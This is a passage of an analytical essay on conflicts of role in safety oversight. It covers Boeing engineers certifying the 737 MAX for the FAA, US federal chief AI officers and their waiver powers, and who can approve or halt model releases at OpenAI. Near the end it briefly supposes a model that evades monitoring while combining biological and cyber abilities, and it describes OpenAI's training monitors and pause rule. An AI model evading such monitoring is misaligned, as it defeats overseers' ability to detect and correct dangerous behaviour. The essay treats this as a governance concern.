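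The same methods could measure how much funding or employment changes AI safety findings. Researchers could give experienced evaluators identical test results, tell each one at random that they were working for the developer or for a prospective customer, and ask whether the model was safe to release. If the researchers planted faults in the results, they could also see which group was more accurate. The bargaining and auditing experiments make some effect likely, but its size is hard to predict from an eight-point gap among auditors reading hypothetical cases and from widespread false reporting in Gujarat.

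## Boeing engineers who certified Boeing aircraft

The auditors in Moore and colleagues' study imagined working for the company they were judging. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees actually checked their own employer's aircraft on behalf of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Their work contributed to the certification of the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

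The fullest account of the engineers' role is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on internal emails and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The emails it quotes are therefore stronger evidence than its conclusions.

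### Who chose them, and whom they could tell

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. Previously, the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of them employees of manufacturers, and each dealt regularly with an FAA contact. In 2005 the agency created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, which delegates the work to a company. Under this program, Boeing appointed its own representatives with little FAA involvement, and paid and supervised them. They approved designs, witnessed tests and judged whether parts of an aircraft met the rules. The FAA still issued the certificate and remained responsible for safety.

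Boeing managers and advisers acted as intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of queries the agency had to answer. After the crashes, the FAA commissioned a review by several countries' aviation authorities. It found that representatives could contact the FAA's Boeing office only with technical questions about an agreed way of showing compliance. The reviewers thought this prevented representatives from raising concerns freely. No rule specifically required representatives to pass concerns on.

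The FAA could dismiss a representative who did the job badly, but it seldom did, and one dismissal under the older arrangement took more than three years. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the earlier representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. This is one person's recollection, but it describes an important change, because the old system had given representatives a personal reason to satisfy the regulator as well as their employer.

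The FAA knew about the problem before it certified the MAX. After investigators found representatives serving Boeing's interests, the FAA reached a settlement, effective January 2016, that required the two most senior people in Boeing's programme to agree that they "will not advocate" for the company.

### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA's Boeing office had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, to cover five families of airliner. Boeing had roughly 60 representatives for each of those engineers. To do all the certification work itself, the FAA would have had to hire many more specialists or certify aircraft much more slowly. The manufacturer's engineers also know the product best, and regulators in other countries delegate for the same reason. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

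The FAA was supposed to delegate routine work and keep anything new or critical to safety. It initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. In February 2017, the unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors warned that expecting a company under financial pressure always to judge its own compliance correctly "contradicts human nature". The unions had an interest in keeping the work inside the agency, but the auditing experiments support their point.

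Defenders of the system cite the safety record. The FAA stated in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years, and from 2010 to 2018 US airlines had a single passenger fatality. This is good evidence that flying can be very safe with extensive delegation, but weaker evidence that delegation works, since pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also keep passengers safe, and many of the aircraft in service were designed before the ODA programme began. The figures also cover only US airlines, so they leave out both MAX crashes.

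### How MCAS won approval

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes, the sensor in use gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots could not recover.

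Boeing already had a more cautious version of MCAS on its military refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the tail only once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the stick. The table uses the committee's documents to trace the decision to approve the riskier version.

| When | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes over ten seconds to respond to MCAS and finds the result "catastrophic" | Never receives the result |
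| June 2013 | A representative accepts a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, "speed trim" | Hears of MCAS mainly as a modification |
| December 2015 | A representative asks whether the failure of one sensor could mislead MCAS | Does not hear of the question |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a stronger MCAS that also works at lower speeds | Flight-test staff learn of the change, but other offices do not |
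| June 2016 | The same representative raises MCAS's repeated activation during a test flight | Does not hear of the concern |
| November 2016 to January 2017 | Boeing submits two safety analyses that cover MCAS | Hands final approval of both to Boeing |

The representative who asked about the sensor raised concerns twice, as an overseer should, so inattention was not the problem. Colleagues met to discuss the second concern and concluded that there was "no real requirement violation". Boeing made minor adjustments to MCAS but did not redesign it to deal with a faulty sensor. In a separate exchange that month, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately.

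Boeing later told the committee that its experts had judged crews able to handle repeated activation with familiar techniques. That judgement depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing's documents gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds, but from 2015 they also recorded the pilot who had taken more than ten. Several representatives knew of the slower result, and none of them told the FAA. They may have sincerely thought it unimportant, since a stake in the outcome can bias even well-meaning people.

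The 2013 episode is better evidence of a conflict of role. According to Boeing's notes, the plan was meant to avoid "greater certification and training impact". The representative was supposed to act for the FAA, yet agreed to a description meant to spare Boeing some of the FAA's scrutiny. Boeing disputes this reading, saying it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the system. MCAS was also technically part of speed trim, so the representative may have thought the description was accurate.

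Even so, Boeing's description of MCAS seems to have affected how the FAA reviewed it. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that MCAS got no detailed review early on because Boeing had described it as a change to an existing system and said it would activate only in limited conditions. None of the FAA's 88 issue papers on features of the MAX dealt specifically with MCAS.

The FAA also made mistakes that had nothing to do with who paid Boeing's representatives. Its flight-test staff knew about the 2016 redesign of MCAS, which raised the maximum movement of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but did not tell the other offices. An official in another office, unaware of the change, agreed to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA had also originally kept the authority to approve both safety analyses. It rejected one that needed corrections, and in the same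 response delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing.

In a further report on the certification in 2021, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, but that gaps in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AVweb. The guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to an existing model. An unfinished FAA review after the first crash had also found gaps in what Boeing told the agency, but no violations. Representatives could apparently follow the rules and still leave the FAA without information it needed.

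### The 2016 survey of representatives

Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, four months before the MAX received its certificate, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of the respondents, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about what would happen if they reported it. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee that they knew of the survey but dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant issue.

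In its detailed account of the first result, the committee writes that representatives "perceived potential" pressure, but in its summary it writes that they had "experienced" it. The difference matters because an engineer might see that a manager could apply pressure even if no manager had done so. Neither version shows how often pressure changed a decision. A single survey of one company's representatives also cannot show whether the ODA programme had increased the pressure. Researchers would need to ask the same questions of representatives under the older system or at another manufacturer.

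If 29% of respondents feared the consequences of reporting pressure, Boeing could not take a small number of complaints as a sign that all was well.

FAA employees also faced pressure. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service believed that outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, so the true share could be quite different. A former FAA engineer also testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the lithium batteries of Boeing's 787 in a steel container. FAA managers did not support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who approved the batteries without the container. After battery fires grounded the 787 in 2013, the FAA required a steel container.

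### What changed after the crashes

Boeing opened a new internal channel for reporting concerns in 2019. In 2021 it separated the administration of its representatives from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it added an ombudsperson to advise them. Shepardson (2021) reports that the FAA agreed to carry out all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, though the inspector general thought "much work remains". AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) adds that the agency had already addressed many of the deficiencies.

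Congress also ordered an outside review in a 2020 law on aircraft certification. An expert panel began work in March 2023 and reported in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel held more than 250 interviews, analysed seven surveys and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents.

The panel concluded that the 2021 reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them. Managers could still punish a representative through salary decisions or the ranking that decides who is furloughed first. Some representatives described changes in their managers' behaviour, or new assignments they had not asked for, after someone raised concerns about interference. Others had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.

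Boeing's annual audit of the engineers among its representatives had a similar weakness, because the supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career also helped assess how well that engineer had done the FAA's work. Elsewhere in the company, managers who decided on pay and promotion might also investigate safety reports from within their own reporting chain. Staff doubted that the new reporting channel was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, which offers little help to someone whose concern is about their manager.

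The panel asked Boeing for measurements showing whether its reforms worked, and Boeing provided none. The panel's evidence on retaliation consists mostly of examples from interviews, with no count of how many people reported each problem. Some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which could have made them more guarded. One panel member managed the FAA office that oversees certification at Boeing, so the panel was not entirely detached from the system. It still criticised the agency, reporting accounts from FAA staff of cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's own oversight team and Boeing's representatives, without consulting them.

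The reforms had side effects. Some employees became reluctant to discuss compliance with representatives, because a heated technical argument could look like interference. The panel also heard that FAA staff were asking representatives about matters outside their delegated work, such as Boeing's suppliers, and told the agency to stop pressing them. This advice is in tension with the House committee's wish for representatives to tell the FAA more, but the two are compatible if representatives are free to volunteer concerns and the FAA does not use them as general informants.

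Boeing kept its delegated powers through all of this. When the panel reported, the company still had more than 1,000 people doing the FAA's work, although experienced ones were leaving faster than Boeing could replace them. In September 2024, the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, and said it was tracking the completion of each one (*Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024). This agreement was only a first step, as some representatives still answered to their old supervisors.

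### Would independent representatives have prevented the crashes?

The evidence that Boeing's representatives worked under pressure is fairly strong. The 2015 settlement, the 2016 survey and the expert panel's interviews all support it, and they come from different sources over more than seven years. The evidence that pressure led to the approval of MCAS is much weaker. In the emails about the sensor and the repeated activation, colleagues explain a worry away, but nobody orders the representative to drop it. An FAA engineer might have accepted the same explanation, especially without knowing about the ten-second test.

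Better communication might have made more difference than changing who employed the engineers. The international reviewers thought that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, which would probably have revealed that MCAS could overpower the pilots' controls. This is plausible, but it assumes FAA managers would have acted on the paper. They had not backed their own engineer on the 787's batteries, and the committee found that they also sided with Boeing against FAA experts on the MAX's rudder cable.

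The crashes also had other causes. A faulty sensor set off each one, and the pilots had no description of MCAS in their manuals. The crew who flew the Indonesian aircraft the day before it crashed regained control by cutting power to the tail's motor, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log. Investigators cannot test whether the MAX would have flown with a safer MCAS if the representatives who certified it had been independent.

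A comparison across many decisions would be more informative. The FAA could check whether faults that emerged in service were more common in the parts of a design that manufacturers' representatives approved than in those its own engineers approved. It would have to adjust for risk, because it is supposed to keep the riskiest parts for itself. It could also compare manufacturers, since the House committee examined only Boeing's programme and other companies may have managed the same conflict better.

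## Chief AI officers in the US government

Chief AI officers in US federal agencies are officially responsible for both promoting AI and managing its risks. They therefore have no instruction to set promotion aside, unlike Boeing's representatives, who were supposed to apply the regulator's rules without regard to the company's interests.

Chief AI officers have been responsible for both promoting AI and managing its risks since the Biden administration created the post across government. In its 2024 memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to appoint these officers. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government’s Use of AI*, lists promoting innovation and managing risks among the officer's duties.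 According to DataGuidance, this work had to be one of the officer's primary roles at large agencies, separate from running data or IT in general.

In April 2025 OMB replaced that memo with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which tells each agency to choose an officer to "champion their agency's AI goals". The White House fact sheet calls the officers advocates and contrasts this role with "overseeing layers of bureaucracy". But M-25-21 gives them at least as many duties to manage risk as to promote AI.

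| Duties to promote AI | Duties to manage its risks |
|---|---|
| Promote responsible innovation and adoption across the agency | Oversee compliance with the risk requirements |
| Advise on preparing the workforce to use AI | Set up a process for deciding which uses are high-impact, and track them centrally |
| Advise the agency head and finance chief on AI investments | Set up processes to monitor how high-impact systems perform |
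| Make sure the agency shares its custom AI code | Set up independent reviews before anyone accepts the risk of a high-impact use |

The duty to promote adoption in M-25-21 covers the whole agency, including high-impact uses of AI. The fact sheet suggests a division that M-25-21 does not make, in which officers promote lower-risk AI and mitigate the risks of higher-impact AI. Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses for 2025, including 215 at Veterans Affairs, according to GovExec (2026).

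### The rules for high-impact AI

M-25-21 defines a use of AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that 15 categories of use meet this definition, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and detecting fraud against government services.

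An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must notify the chief AI officer in writing. The official does not need the officer's approval, but the officer can reopen the question at any time and declare the use high-impact.

High-impact uses need seven minimum safeguards. The agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it in use and train the people who operate it. It must also provide suitable human oversight, give people a way to appeal harmful decisions where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public.

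The impact assessment includes a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk, but the reviewer cannot block the system. Vought also encourages agencies to give the job of accepting risk to officials who are accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. That creates another conflict of role below the chief AI officer, because the person who signs for the risk also needs the system to succeed.

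The chief AI officer may waive safeguards for a particular system, in coordination with other relevant officials. The officer must first determine in writing, from a risk assessment of that system and its context, that the safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid.

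Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the safeguards. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely discontinue it. M-25-21 makes agencies and their chief AI officers responsible for this. It states that the officer can waive a safeguard, but does not state that the officer can order a shutdown alone.

### Adoption goals and waivers in the same hands

M-25-21 requires large agencies to publish a strategy with goals for adopting AI, which the chief AI officer is supposed to champion. Suppose an agency promises in its strategy to have a tool for screening benefit claims by the end of the year, but the independent review would delay it by three months. The officer who championed the tool also decides whether the delay is an unacceptable impediment. The auditing experiments suggest that even an honest officer could easily judge this differently from someone with no stake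 in the strategy.

The officer also has a say in two other ways a system can avoid the full safeguards, both of which leave less of a record than a waiver does.

| Way to avoid the full safeguards | Who decides | Record that M-25-21 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The chief AI officer | Written determination, report to OMB within 30 days, public summary, yearly certification |
| Finding that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact | Another agency official, whom the chief AI officer can overrule | Written notice to the officer, public summary |
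| Pilot of limited scale and duration | The chief AI officer, who certifies it | Central record of the certification |

None of this benefits the officer personally, but bonuses could. A Department of the Interior document on buying AI (2026) suggests exploring "recognition and bonuses" for responsible risk acceptance "tied to acceleration". The suggestion is not specific to chief AI officers, but an official who could earn such a bonus would have a conflict of interest as well as a conflict of role.

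### What agencies did at the deadline

Agencies prepared for waivers but rarely reported granting any. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* covers 20 compliance plans from 2025. All but three plans addressed waivers, and no agency reported approving one. Some agencies set their own limits. The Department of Transportation has a committee on safety, rights and security that advises its chief AI officer, and the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

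After the deadline, FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Energy's chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

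The stop rule had some effect. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. Veterans Affairs reported on the safeguards for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, although its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

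Other agencies reclassified high-impact uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for the two deployed uses it had listed, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These may have been sensible corrections, since an office assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights.

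The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) relied more heavily on such findings. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reported on the DHS inventory from January 2026, which listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Without those determinations, the high-impact group would have been almost twice as large. For most of the 46, DHS explained that the AI supported decisions but was not their principal basis.

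DHS published its next update in July, three months after the deadline. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased its earlier entries about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had moved a licence plate reader, operational since September 2025, back to pilot status. Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards. The department also upgraded an airport screening tool to high-impact and retired a tool that scored how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond.

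This record shows that agencies avoided safeguards mostly by reclassifying systems, but it is weak evidence that the chief AI officers' promotional role was the reason. The inventories do not show who made each decision or whether the officer questioned it. Safeguards also take work, so even an official with no interest in promoting AI might want to drop the label that requires them. OMB could learn more by having reviewers with no adoption duties classify a random sample of the system descriptions without seeing the agencies' labels, then comparing the two sets of labels.

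### What inspectors found

Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within but do not run their programmes, have begun to make similar comparisons. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) examined a pilot with the software company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that the inspector general believed the use was high-impact, but SBA managers said it was not, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general seems to have the better argument, because M-25-21 lists fraud detection as a presumed high-impact use.

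The agency had also not convened its AI governance board or set up a process for identifying high-impact uses. It agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations. The case is a clear example of managers treating a risk too lightly, but lack of capacity could explain it as well as enthusiasm for AI could, since the agency was behind on most of OMB's requirements, including those meant to speed up adoption.

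A separate inspector general found inconsistent records of data quality checks on high-impact models at the IRS, the US tax agency (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). Poor records make it harder for anyone outside the programme to tell whether an official was right to accept a risk.

Central guidance can also narrow the group of AI uses treated as high-impact. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). An officer who wanted to treat such a tool as high-impact would now have to go against that advice.

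### A broader waiver at Homeland Security

A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 goes well beyond M-25-21. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, the directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance.

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the officer could lift a ban "with no independent review from the privacy or civil rights offices". He added that the directive requires no notice to Congress or the public and sets no expiry date. A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21's reporting rules should still apply to waivers of its minimum safeguards, but they may not apply to waivers of a ban that exists only in the department's own directive.

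Wilkinson does not report that anyone has used the new power. It is also unclear who could. The department's previous chief AI officer, Antoine McCord, left the post in August 2026, and in October GovCIO Media & Research's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* still listed the holder as "Unknown". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that President Trump ordered agencies to use in place of "AI" in September.)

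### Officers with more than one post

McCord had also been the department's chief information officer, the executive in charge of its IT. There seems to be no official count of such double appointments, but GovCIO's list gives a rough idea. It covers 25 departments and agencies, and the chief AI officer is unknown for six of them. At least nine of the named officers also held another senior data or technology post, and four of them were permanent or acting chief information officers.

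A survey by the Data Foundation and Deloitte found that 30% of responding federal chief data officers were also chief AI officers in 2025. Only 12% of the 189 people contacted replied, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats*, so the true share could be quite different.

M-25-21 allows officials who hold other posts to serve as chief AI officer if they have significant expertise in AI, and it drops the earlier requirement that AI be a primary role at large agencies. The most obvious problem is lack of time. Taka Ariga, who held three posts at once at the personnel office, including chief AI officer, told GovCIO that "while responsibilities multiplied, time did not". A chief information officer who is also chief AI officer may also have to judge a system that they chose or paid for.

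### The case for one senior official

Ariga also argued that the arrangement can speed up decisions and make accountability clearer. Nick Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, said it means the person deciding whether to adopt AI understands whether the agency's data are good enough for the AI to work. In Nextgov's *Industry’s take on the chief artificial intelligence officer role* (2024), Denise Zheng of the contractor Accenture Federal Services argued that officers with two posts are more effective early on because colleagues already know them.

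There is also a good argument for combining promotion and risk management. Delaying a tool that works withholds its benefits, and the White House cites software that helps Veterans Affairs clinicians find lung nodules in cancer screening. An officer who helps staff obtain useful tools will probably hear about new projects early, when they are easy to change, whereas staff might avoid an officer who could only refuse. These expectations are reasonable, but nobody has compared agencies that combine the roles with agencies that separate them. The claim that combining them makes accountability clear is also weaker than it sounds, because M-25-21 directs agencies to let officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept risk.

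Several checks on the officer remain. Each large agency must have a governance board that includes members responsible for privacy and civil rights. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs the board, and the chief AI officer is only vice-chair. Agencies also report waivers to OMB, whose *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) includes them in annual reporting. But OMB also wrote the instruction to accelerate adoption, so it has its own conflict of role. Desouza warns in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (2026) that the present emphasis on speed may produce uneven results across agencies.

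Inspectors general have no duty to promote AI, and the SBA case shows that they can challenge a classification. But they usually get involved late, and they can only recommend changes. Journalists and civil liberties groups have used the public inventories to spot downgrades, but this works only when agencies publish on time and leave the old entries in place.

### Chief AI officers in companies

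Companies have also adopted the job title of chief AI officer. Forrester's *The New Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer Role* predicted that the federal requirement would speed the role's spread to the private sector, and presented balancing the roles of champion and risk manager as a feature of the job. Companies have no common rule on whom the officer reports to. IBM's *CISA chief AI officer follow-up* describes the post's place in the hierarchy as "still fluid" at many organisations, whereas M-25-21 requires federal officers to be senior enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary or an equivalent official.

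The promotional role can also be more commercial in a company. Zheng was both Accenture Federal Services' chief AI officer and the leader of its federal data and AI practice, so the same person was responsible for the firm's own use of AI and for a business that supplies AI services to clients. A company's officer who sets aside an internal safeguard has no duty under M-25-21 to report it to OMB or publish a summary, so outsiders would find it much harder to learn how often that happens than to count federal waivers.

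## Who can stop a model release at OpenAI

Federal agencies have to report when they waive AI safeguards, but an AI company can usually release a model without revealing who approved it. OpenAI has at least published its procedure in its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out who tests a new model, who gives advice and who decides whether to release it.

The procedure comes from the framework's second version, dated April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August it announced a revision, so parts of the procedure may change.

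### From test results to a decision

OpenAI applies the framework to every frontier model it plans to release and to some systems it uses only internally. Staff check whether a model can help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. A model that reaches the High level in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development.

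Staff first run automated tests and compare the results with scores, chosen in advance, that suggest a model may have reached one of these levels. They test a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, so the results reflect what a determined attacker could get from it. If the results need a closer look, experts probe the model further. OpenAI may also bring in outside testers, but the company decides when that is necessary.

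The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as a team of internal safety leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has reached a dangerous level and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, further testing or stronger safeguards. Under the framework, its recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Like Circuit's instruction to its shuttle operators, this guidance may make reviewers slower to object.

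"OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates, makes the final decision. Leadership can reject the group's advice or decide without it, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster" a release. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and funds the safety work. A member who kept recommending delays would therefore need Altman or his designate to reappoint them. There is no public evidence that this dependence has ever changed a recommendation.

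The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand reports. The framework gives the board the power to reverse a decision but does not state whether the committee can use that power alone.

| Step | Who | What they can do | Other role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | OpenAI's safety researchers, sometimes with outside testers | Report what the model can do and how well the safeguards work | The researchers work for the company that built the model |
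| Advise | Safety Advisory Group | Recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards | Members hold senior jobs in the company, and leadership appoints them to the group |
| Decide | The chief executive or a designate | Approve or refuse the release, and accept any remaining risk | The chief executive runs the business |
| Oversee | Safety and Security Committee | Review decisions, demand reports and, under commitments made in 2025, halt a release | Members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of the company |
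| Overrule | The full board | Reverse a decision or order a different course | The board includes the chief executive |

Competition can also affect the safety standard itself. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The public announcement is a useful check because the chief executive, who feels the competitive pressure, also makes the final decision.

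Ordinary employees have no authority to stop a release. They can report a suspected violation of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

They have more power over training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch for dangerous behaviour while a model trains or takes tests. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. As at Hanford, nobody has to prove the danger before stopping. The research teams share this responsibility even though they presumably also want the training to finish.

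### The committee's history

ITPro's *OpenAI says it’s charting a "path to AGI"* reported that OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, alongside news that it had begun training its next frontier model. Altman was one of four directors on the committee, with Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Five senior employees also belonged to it, including the chief scientist and the head of preparedness. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes, so several members were reviewing work they were responsible for.

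That September, OpenAI turned it into an independent "Board oversight committee" with authority to delay launches over safety concerns, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. Altman and the employees left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. OpenAI said the committee and the board had reviewed the safety evaluations of o1, a model it released that month.

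Altman's departure from the committee removed the clearest conflict of role, in which the person who approved a release also helped review it. But he remained on the full board, which can reverse his decisions. The framework does not require him to step aside when the board reviews one of them, although the board's own rules may. Kolter had no management job at OpenAI, but he had commercial ties to the industry as a co-founder of Gray Swan AI, which tests the security of AI models.

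The committee's powers grew in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit that controlled it became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, had examined the plan, and OpenAI made safety commitments to them.

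The committee would remain part of the Foundation. It could require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the model fell within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair could not sit on the company's board, but could attend its meetings and receive its information. The company's directors would have to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security.

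The committee's most important power is to halt a release even when the model is within the thresholds, because it does not have to show that anyone broke a rule. It could stop a model that the Safety Advisory Group and Altman had both concluded was acceptable. The rule about shareholders' interests is probably weaker protection, since instructions to be impartial did not remove the bias in Moore and colleagues' experiments. Directors who also work on revenue forecasts may find it hard to set them aside when they judge safety.

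When the reorganisation took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the other committee members had to judge releases for the Foundation while sharing responsibility for the business. The Foundation also held about 26% of the company, so a successful release would increase the charity's wealth. Committee members would not personally receive that money, and a disastrous release would hurt the Foundation too, but the stake gives the Foundation a financial reason to want models released.

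OpenAI's later documents hardly mention the committee's stronger powers. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, places the committee on the Foundation's board, as the commitments require. But it mentions the committee only in connection with updates to the framework itself. For details of who decides on releases, it refers readers to the April 2025 framework, which predates the commitments, so someone who read only the two frameworks would underestimate what the committee can do.

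### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, and the company was merging safety and research under a new vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The new vice president is probably Amelia Glaese. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) identifies her as the vice president of research, and Politis' *OpenAI's New Astra Model Triggers Tougher Safety Measures*, which draws on Reuters, describes her as overseeing the company's safety work.

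An executive in charge of both research and safety has a conflict of role, because the research teams exist to make models more capable and the safety teams may need to slow that work down. The merger could also help safety, because OpenAI wants to apply its methods for making models behave as intended throughout training, which is easier if the people who train the models work with the people who check them.

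In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper reported that the company had divided this work among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of a stock market listing, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

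OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article. The spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the reply to the article and acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

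The two accounts agree on more than the headline suggests, since both describe senior specialists handling separate risks. The specialists could sit in different teams, as the Financial Times reported, and still share a manager, as OpenAI replied. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether that still counts as a team. OpenAI knows its own organisation best, but it had a reason to play down the change because closing a safety team shortly before a listing would look bad. The newspaper had no such stake, but as an outsider it could more easily mistake a change of managers for a closure.

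For the release decision, it matters more whether somebody still considers all the evidence about a model together. Specialists who judge biological and cyber risk separately might find each acceptable, yet the model could be dangerous because it can evade monitoring while using both abilities. Constantin argued that no single team now saw all the evidence. Jain might, since all the specialists report to her, and the Safety Advisory Group should see it in the reports on each model. But Jain also manages other safety work, and the advisory group depends on what the testers send it.

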